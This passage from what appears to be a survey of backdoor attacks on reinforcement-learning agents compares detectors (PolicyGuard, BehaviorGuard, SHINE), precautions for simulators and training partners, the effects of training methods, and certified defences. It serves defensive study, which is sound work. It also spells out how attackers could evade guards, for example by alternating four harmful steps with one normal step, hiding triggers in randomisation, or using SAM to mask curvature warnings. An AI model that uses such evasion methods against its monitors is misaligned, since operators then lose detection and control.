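Planning each correction in the two races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. With a simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second, that would take 0.2 seconds, which is too long for a robot that adjusts its joints dozens of times a second. In the phone network, 50 simulated steps were enough, and a correction took 26 milliseconds on average. Controllers in such networks have between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to respond, so the method is too slow only for those with the shortest deadlines.

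The short planning horizon is another limit. Four steps are enough to detect that a robot is about to fall, but in BLAST the victim leaves the battle and its teammates die later, so a planner would probably have to look much further ahead to detect the mistake.

### PolicyGuard: a warning at each step

PolicyGuard learns from 20,000 clean episodes of observations and chosen actions, then measures how unfamiliar each new step is. It works without a known trigger or the policy's action probabilities.

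A recurrent network first summarises the episode so far as a point $h$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, then compares this point with a set of learned reference points $Z$. The main part of the uncertainty is

$$U(h) \approx k(h,h) - k_{hZ}\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,k_{hZ}^\top$$

where $k$ measures similarity, $k_{hZ}$ lists the similarities between the new point and the reference points, and $K_{ZZ}$ holds those among the reference points. The full formula adds a term for uncertainty about the model's values at the reference points.

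With a single reference point at distance $d$, and similarity that fades over a length $\gamma$, this reduces to

$$U = 1 - e^{-d^2/\gamma^2}$$

The uncertainty is 0.01 at a distance of $0.1\gamma$ and 0.98 at $2\gamma$, so it is low for steps that resemble clean play and high for unfamiliar ones.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but detection at run time has to happen before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the moves so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, scores each combination, and averages the middle half of the scores. Accuracy levelled off above 64 recorded episodes.

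*PolicyGuard* reports the probability that a random triggered step scores higher than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5. The "hard-coded" victims switch to a losing policy through an "if" statement instead of a trained backdoor.

| Game | PolicyGuard, trained | SHINE, trained | PolicyGuard, hard-coded | SHINE, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
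| Run to Goal, humanoids | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Sumo | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Although SHINE had the advantage of seeing the whole episode, PolicyGuard did better in every game except the ant race with trained victims. An adapted version of PolicyCleanse averaged 0.72 on trained victims and 0.50 on hard-coded ones. *PolicyGuard* attributes the second result to the lack of a learned backdoor. But PolicyCleanse searches by playing against the victim, so it doesn't depend on the victim's weights. The hard-coded victims may respond only to the exact trigger, which gives such a search no partial success to build on.

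Even with a score of 0.9, an operator has to choose a threshold that balances missed triggers against false alarms. On Pong agents attacked with Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At that rate, an agent that acts ten times a second would produce an average of one false alarm every second during clean operation. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

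Operators have some time to respond after a trigger, because the backdoored agents in these experiments usually needed at least 7 malicious steps in a row to fail in Atari, and at least 10 in the robot games. PolicyGuard's scores cover only the first four steps after each trigger, so they reflect warnings that come early enough to act on. PolicyGuard only detects triggered behaviour, so the operator has to decide what to do after a warning.

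### Access, delay and cost

| Guard | What it needs from the policy | What else it needs | When it can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation filter | Its actions | Clean observations | Before the policy acts |
| Neuron ranges | Its internal activity | 10,000 clean episodes | Not tested step by step |
| BehaviorGuard | Its action probabilities | 1,000 clean episodes | After five flagged steps |
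| Plan2Cleanse | Its actions | A simulator and known triggers | At the first move that resembles a trigger |
| PolicyGuard | Its actions | 20,000 clean episodes | At the first unfamiliar step, with a warning only |

A customer who can only send observations and receive actions can't use BehaviorGuard unless the supplier also provides the probabilities. Plan2Cleanse needs less from the supplier but much more from the operator, who must have a fast, trustworthy simulator and a way to copy the real situation into it.

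In single-agent games, Yu and colleagues needed 19 minutes to calibrate BehaviorGuard. Running 1,000 episodes then took 16.2 minutes with BehaviorGuard and 13.8 without it, an increase of 18%. SHINE took 6.75 hours to prepare but added no running time afterwards. At these rates, SHINE takes less total time after about 150,000 episodes. The observation filter was much slower, at 1.29 hours per 1,000 episodes, and Vyas and colleagues report that running it took them several days.

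PolicyGuard's latency was about 9% lower than SHINE's when both scored individual steps. That comparison excludes the effort of collecting 20,000 clean episodes, which might be negligible in a game but very large for a real robot.

### Where the clean baseline comes from

All these guards except Plan2Cleanse depend on a record of clean behaviour. If the record comes from the suspect policy playing without triggers, the guard can detect a change when a trigger appears. It can't show that the policy has a backdoor, because any small shifts the backdoor causes in ordinary play are already in the record. Showing this would require recordings from an independently trained clean policy.

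Fitting a filter to logs from live use is risky, because the logs may include attacks. Uddin and colleagues fitted their observation filter to data in which 10% of the samples contained triggers. Against one attack, the filter's recovery fell from 99.9% to zero, because it treated the trigger as part of normal variation.

Unfamiliar opponents can also cause false alarms, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a harmless new opponent makes a clean policy exceed BehaviorGuard's threshold on 30% of steps instead of 5%. Even if the steps were independent, five flags in a row would become almost 7,800 times as common. Recalibrating on games against the new opponent would reduce these false alarms, but if that opponent is the attacker, the guard would then treat triggered behaviour as normal. The operator should therefore recalibrate with opponents from a trusted source and keep the old threshold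 for unfamiliar ones.

### Attackers who know about the guard

An attacker who knows BehaviorGuard's settings can train the victim to misbehave for four steps, act normally for one, and repeat. The guard intervenes only after five flagged steps in a row, so it would never intervene here, even though 80% of the victim's actions are harmful. Intervening when eight of the last ten steps are flagged would catch this pattern but produce more false alarms. Yu and colleagues leave to future work attackers who deliberately keep their drift low.

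Some existing attacks might get past the guard unmodified. The Supply-Chain Backdoor causes mistakes that last one to four steps, so with a window of five steps, the mistake would usually end before BehaviorGuard could respond. The one-lane crash in the Stop-and-Go experiments takes about a second. A guard that checks ten times a second would wait for half of that time, then replace only half of the remaining actions.

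*PolicyGuard* includes the most direct tests of attackers who adapt. In the competitive games, victims trained to look normal either failed to learn the backdoor or lost much of their ordinary strength. In Breakout, the researchers optimised the image trigger to look familiar to the detector. After they retrained the detector, it still scored 0.84, probably because the harmful actions soon led to unfamiliar situations. An attacker who wants only one brief mistake would cause fewer of those situations for the detector to pick up.

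Attackers can also exploit the fallback. Suppose a guard makes a car brake whenever the car's policy behaves strangely. Another driver who discovers a manoeuvre that sets off the guard can cause the sudden braking that starts a traffic jam, even if the policy has no backdoor. Before deployment, testers should put the guard around a clean policy, train an opponent to provoke as many interventions as possible, and compare the results with the guard on and off.

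## Securing the simulator, the training partners and the training run

A company that trains its own policy can try to prevent backdoors as well as search for them afterwards. Each precaution in the table guards against a particular attacker. None of them helps when a contractor does the training, because the contractor would also control the checks.

| Precaution | Attacker it targets | What can get past it | Evidence |
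|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Simulator author | Compiled code, learned models, reviewers' mistakes | Recommended but untested |
| Comparing actions sent and executed | Simulator author who replaces actions | Tampering with observations or rewards alone | Proposal |
| Second simulator | Simulator author | Faults in components that both simulators share | Proposal |
| Partners without memory | Supplier of opponents or teammates | Short triggers visible in recent frames | Proposal |
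| Logging partners' losses | Supplier of opponents | Rare or irregular rewards | Proposal |
| Varied opponents | Supplier of opponents | The Supply-Chain Backdoor | Partly tested, with poor results |
| Choice of training methods | Someone who alters rewards | Attacks that leave rewards alone | Tested, mostly on single agents |
| Certified training | Someone who edits part of a stored dataset | Tampering spread over most episodes | Proved and tested for single agents |

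### Reading the simulator's code

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* recommends simulators whose code the company can read, either open-source or its own, but warns that reading the code can still miss an attack. Signs of Daze would be code that compares the agent's action with a fixed target, tracks a punishment across steps, or returns an observation without advancing the physics. There is little reason for a simulator without a backdoor to compare actions with a fixed target, so any code that treats one particular action differently is worth investigating.

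The published attack is a wrapper with three short routines, which someone reading the code carefully would probably notice. The same logic would be much harder to find in a large simulator with compiled parts, and a learned world model has no such code to inspect. The review should cover wrappers and replay buffers as well as the physics engine, and the company should then pin the version it reviewed, since an update could add unreviewed code.

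### Why random variation makes good cover

Domain randomisation can hide both a trigger and the random actions that follow it. In the Daze experiments, the physical depth camera sometimes returned zeros for part of the image when it faced a bright object. A simulator could legitimately reproduce this fault, and an attacker could hide a trigger among the simulated faults. Robotics teams also run hundreds or thousands of simulations in parallel, so nobody watches most of the training.

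The company can add all the random variation in its own code and record every change, so that any unrecorded change to an image or an action needs explaining. Turning off the vendor's randomisation for a test is a weaker check, because the same switch could turn off the attack.

### Checking that the simulator did what it was told

A malicious simulator can misreport which action it carried out, so the company has to infer the action from the resulting movement. The detector that Liu and colleagues built into their malicious opponent learned to recognise the victim's moves from 100,000 examples of random play. A defender could train a similar network and compare its output with the actions sent to the simulator.

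Single mismatches would mean little. In Q\*bert, Daze replaced actions on about 0.12% of 15 million training steps, or 18,000 steps, while a detector with the same 0.5% error rate as theirs would raise 75,000 false alarms. But the replaced actions come in spells of eight. If the detector's errors were independent, three in a row would occur by chance only about

$$15{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005^3 \approx 2$$

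times. With six actions to choose from, random replacement would cause three mismatches in a row in about 94% of the spells, which is more than 2,000 times. Real errors would cluster, for example while a paddle is pressed against the edge of the screen, so the gap would be narrower than this. The check is most useful early in training, since Daze intervenes less as the agent learns to obey.

### Running a second simulator alongside

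The company can also start two simulators from the same state, send both the same action and compare the results. Daze doesn't change the physics, so comparing ordinary steps would reveal nothing wrong. The comparison has to include some triggered steps and cover the images as well as the positions. If the trigger appears on 1% of steps, about 300 steps give a 95% chance of including at least one triggered step. At 0.3%, it takes about 1,000 steps.

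Comparing the two simulators takes little work, but a vendor could delay the attack until a million steps have passed, so the company should sample steps throughout training. It should also reset both simulators to the same state before each comparison, because even two simulators without a backdoor handle collisions slightly differently, and the differences grow over a long run.

Training a second policy in the second simulator takes more compute, but it provides the independent clean policy that many of the earlier tests need, as long as the two simulators don't share a wrapper or a physics library. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* doesn't test either kind of comparison or the action check.

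A second source also matters because most of the later defences need clean data, which a malicious simulator can't supply. At a trigger rate of 1%, a 1,000-step episode contains about ten triggers, and a backdoored policy will take the harmful action in response to most of them. A guard calibrated on such episodes would treat that action as normal. SHINE can repair a policy without a clean environment, but retraining in this simulator would probably fail because it would keep penalising the policy for ignoring the trigger. Recordings from real hardware would avoid the problem. In the Daze experiments, the real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but this had little effect on the robots' performance.

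### Partners that can't keep a secret agenda

None of these checks would expose a malicious opponent, because it follows the rules of a simulator that nobody has tampered with. Liu and colleagues mention a practical weakness of their attack: the opponent has to add up the reward it has given away and switch between playing to win and playing to lose, which is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. A company could therefore accept training partners only as network weights, load them into its own code and allow no recurrent layers. Refusing executable code also prevents the supplier from accessing the training machine's memory.

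Using partners whose networks have no memory may not be enough to prevent the attack. The agents in those experiments saw the ten most recent frames at once. The trigger took four steps and the victim's response another four, so a network without memory could see both and start to lose. A few steps later it would have no record of the trigger, unless the game still showed some sign of it, such as a paddle left in an unusual place. Showing partners fewer frames would make the attack harder, though it might also make them play worse. Partners that see only part of the environment may need memory to play well at all.

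### Looking for wins that come too easily

Episodes in Surround were longer in attacked training than in clean training, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable differences between the two in the usual summary statistics. When the opponent started a trigger on 1% of ordinary steps, the average episode lasted 1,837 steps in attacked training and 1,241 in clean training, with 95% confidence intervals of ±95 and ±77. A company would notice that 48% difference if it had a clean run for comparison. At the same trigger rate, the victim's average return during training was almost unchanged in all three games.

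The victim's returns are less likely to expose an attacker who uses the trigger rarely. In Pong, a 3% trigger rate visibly weakened the victim, but a 1% rate left its ordinary return at 18.8, compared with 18.9 for a clean victim. The trigger success rate was almost the same, at 33.4% and 34.4%.

A better log would record what the partner did, how the victim responded and how many points the victim gained soon afterwards. With six actions each, there are about 1.7 million ways to pair a four-step run by one player with a four-step run by the other. Most would occur too rarely to analyse. Further results in Pong suggest where to start. When the target response was to move down three times, these triggers had the following success rates:

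| Opponent's trigger moves | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| Up, up, up | 65.1% |
| Down, down, down | 42.3% |
| Three steps without moving | 39.7% |
| Up, up, down | 14.5% |
| Down, no move, up | 14.5% |

Repeated responses were also easier to teach than mixed ones. If the log covers only runs of a single repeated move, the number of pairs falls from 1.7 million to 36. An attacker could avoid the log by using a mixed pattern, but the backdoor would probably be much weaker.

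The company should then look at how the partner loses. Weak players also miss the ball in Pong or steer into walls in Surround, so the company should compare the partner's play with its own play at other times. Suppose the partner normally concedes within 20 steps 5% of the time, but does so 60% of the time after one particular exchange. In 30 such exchanges, it would concede about 18 times instead of the usual one or two.

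### What varied opponents achieved

Liu and colleagues conclude from two experiments that the victim stays vulnerable even when it trains against many opponents, which gives a malicious one less influence. In the first, in the volleyball version of Pong, one attacker faced one victim on the other team while the other two players behaved normally. The trigger worked 42.1% of the time, and the victim's return fell from 12.5 to 6.7 when trigger moves filled 30% of the steps. When both players on the opposing team were victims, the trigger worked on them 39.3% and 37.7% of the time. The second experiment was the fine-tuning in Surround described earlier, after which the trigger still worked 69.5% of the time.

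A careful company would rotate a pool of opponents from the start of training, which neither experiment did. The attacker took part in the volleyball training throughout, and in Surround the normal players arrived after the victim had already learned the backdoor. If one opponent in ten were malicious and used a 3% trigger rate, the overall rate would be about 0.3%. The lowest rate in the Pong experiments was 1%, which worked about as well as 3%, so diluting the triggers may not give much protection on its own.

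The trusted opponents could do more by making likely trigger moves themselves and then playing to win, the remedy already suggested for fine-tuning. In the earlier invented example, obeying costs the victim 0.2 points and earns it about 0.74 if the opponent pays up. If the opponent pays after only a share $q$ of the triggers, the average gain is

$$0.74q - 0.2$$

which is negative once $q$ falls below about 27%. The trusted opponents would have to make the trigger moves about three times as often as the malicious one. This is feasible for a handful of repeated moves but not for every possible sequence. A victim with memory might also learn to recognise the malicious opponent by its style, and obey only when it is playing.

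### Training methods that help or hinder a backdoor

Networks can gradually lose their ability to learn during long training runs, and developers use several methods to prevent this. In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Ma and colleagues tested how seven of these methods affect backdoors, using 14,664 cases. The main 9,024 cases cover every combination of eight settings (each method alone and a baseline with none), four attacks, 47 backdoor tasks, two stages of attack and three seeds. In the other 5,640 cases, they used several methods together.

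On average, only SAM, the sharpness-aware minimisation described earlier, made backdoors worse. The table gives the average trigger success rate over the four attacks. The walking task is Bipedal Walker and the landing task is Lunar Lander.

| Method | Attack during training, robotic tasks | Attack after training, robotic tasks | Attack after training, walking and landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 17.8% | 23.4% |
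| Limiting the size of weights | 53.6% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| Layer normalisation | 45.5% | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| SAM | 60.2% | 32.6% | 29.5% |
| SAM with weight limits and spectral normalisation | 60.6% | 41.8% | 23.7% |

SAM made almost no difference when the attacker tampered with training from the start. It helped attackers when they added the backdoor to a finished policy, except in the simplest control tasks, where it slightly reduced their success. A company therefore has little reason to avoid SAM when it trains from scratch, but should be careful about using it to fine-tune a policy on data it doesn't trust. The company can't stop an attacker from using SAM on a released policy, but it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy so that customers can check that they have the original.

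The other methods aren't dependable defences. Limiting the size of weights reduced trigger success on average but raised it in the walking and landing tasks. When the attack came after training, limiting the weights also cut performance without the trigger by about 20%.

Ma and colleagues explain SAM's effect with a theorem. At each step, the learner moves the weights along a gradient $g$, which is partly due to the backdoor and partly, in the component $r$, due to ordinary training. SAM multiplies the influence of a poisoned example by

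$$1 + \frac{\rho\,\lambda_b\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the weight changes that SAM tests and $\lambda_b$ is how sharply the training loss curves in the backdoor's direction. With $\rho = 0.01$, $\lambda_b = 100$, $\lVert g\rVert = 1$ and $\lVert r\rVert = 0.9$, the factor is 1.81. The proof assumes that all poisoned examples pull in the same direction, and that this direction doesn't interact with ordinary learning. Nothing in the formula is specific to malicious examples, so SAM might also strengthen other rare lessons.

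Sharp curvature could serve as a warning sign, because the range of curvature was more than seven times as wide during attacks as in normal training. But curvature ranged from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one task and from about −26,000 to 36,000 in another, so no single threshold would work for both. SAM also reduced the sharpness caused by backdoors to about 2% of its usual level, so the method that most helps the attacker would also hide the warning sign.

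These results come from single agents, but an appendix reports tests of one attack and two of the methods in two competitive games with several learning agents. With MADDPG, an algorithm that trains agents centrally, adding a backdoor to finished policies almost never worked without SAM, but worked 17% and 21% of the time with it. Layer normalisation reduced the success of attacks during training from 65.4% to 0.7% in one game and from 49.7% to 10.4% in the other. This effect is much larger than in the single-agent tasks, and the test is worth repeating with more attacks. All the attacks in the study alter rewards, so the study provides no evidence about Daze or malicious opponents.

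### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such defence for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It divides the recorded episodes into groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one episode affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If the winning action leads by more than $2K$ votes, adding or removing $K$ episodes can't change the result.

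Suppose 50 policies vote on what a car should do, and 35 choose to brake while 15 choose to continue. The lead is 20, so the decision is safe against nine changes, where adding or removing an episode counts as one change and replacing an episode counts as two. Some votes are closer, such as how to move in Pong when the ball is almost at the paddle. For these, Wu and colleagues can add the votes from the last few steps, because the right action often stays the same for a while.

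COPA can also give a lower limit on the total reward, but only for games with a fixed list of actions and no randomness. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* removed both restrictions in 2025 by adding carefully measured noise during training, so that no small part of the data has much influence. One of its guarantees is that the clean and poisoned policies choose the same action in a given state, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The other concerns the expected return $J$. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, then

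$$J(\text{poisoned}) \geq e^{-\epsilon}\left(J(\text{clean}) - b\delta\right)$$

for any attack that changes at most $r$ episodes, or $r$ single steps, depending on how the company trained the policy. The number $\epsilon$ grows with $r$. With $b = 20$, a clean return of 18 and $\delta = 0.001$, the guaranteed return is 10.9 if $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 6.6 if $\epsilon = 1$. In experiments, the method guaranteed at least half the clean return with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA.

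The guarantee about returns offers little protection against backdoors because it assumes that nobody interferes with the agent's observations or actions after deployment, and a backdoored policy performs well under those conditions anyway. The guarantee about single actions is more relevant, because it can apply to an observation that contains the trigger. With COPA's voting, an operator could record the winning action's lead at every step and treat a narrow lead as a warning, although this would need testing.

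The 2025 guarantee covers tampering while the dataset is being recorded, as long as it affects few enough episodes. It does not cover tampering during live training, because the agent's behaviour changes what it experiences next, and there is no fixed clean dataset to compare with. A dataset recorded from a simulator running Daze would also exceed the limit on affected episodes. With a trigger on 1% of steps, only about one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 would contain no trigger.

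Both certificates also assume a single learner. Liu and colleagues suggest extending such guarantees to malicious opponents. The limit would then have to apply to something other than the number of altered episodes, because the opponent takes part in every episode.
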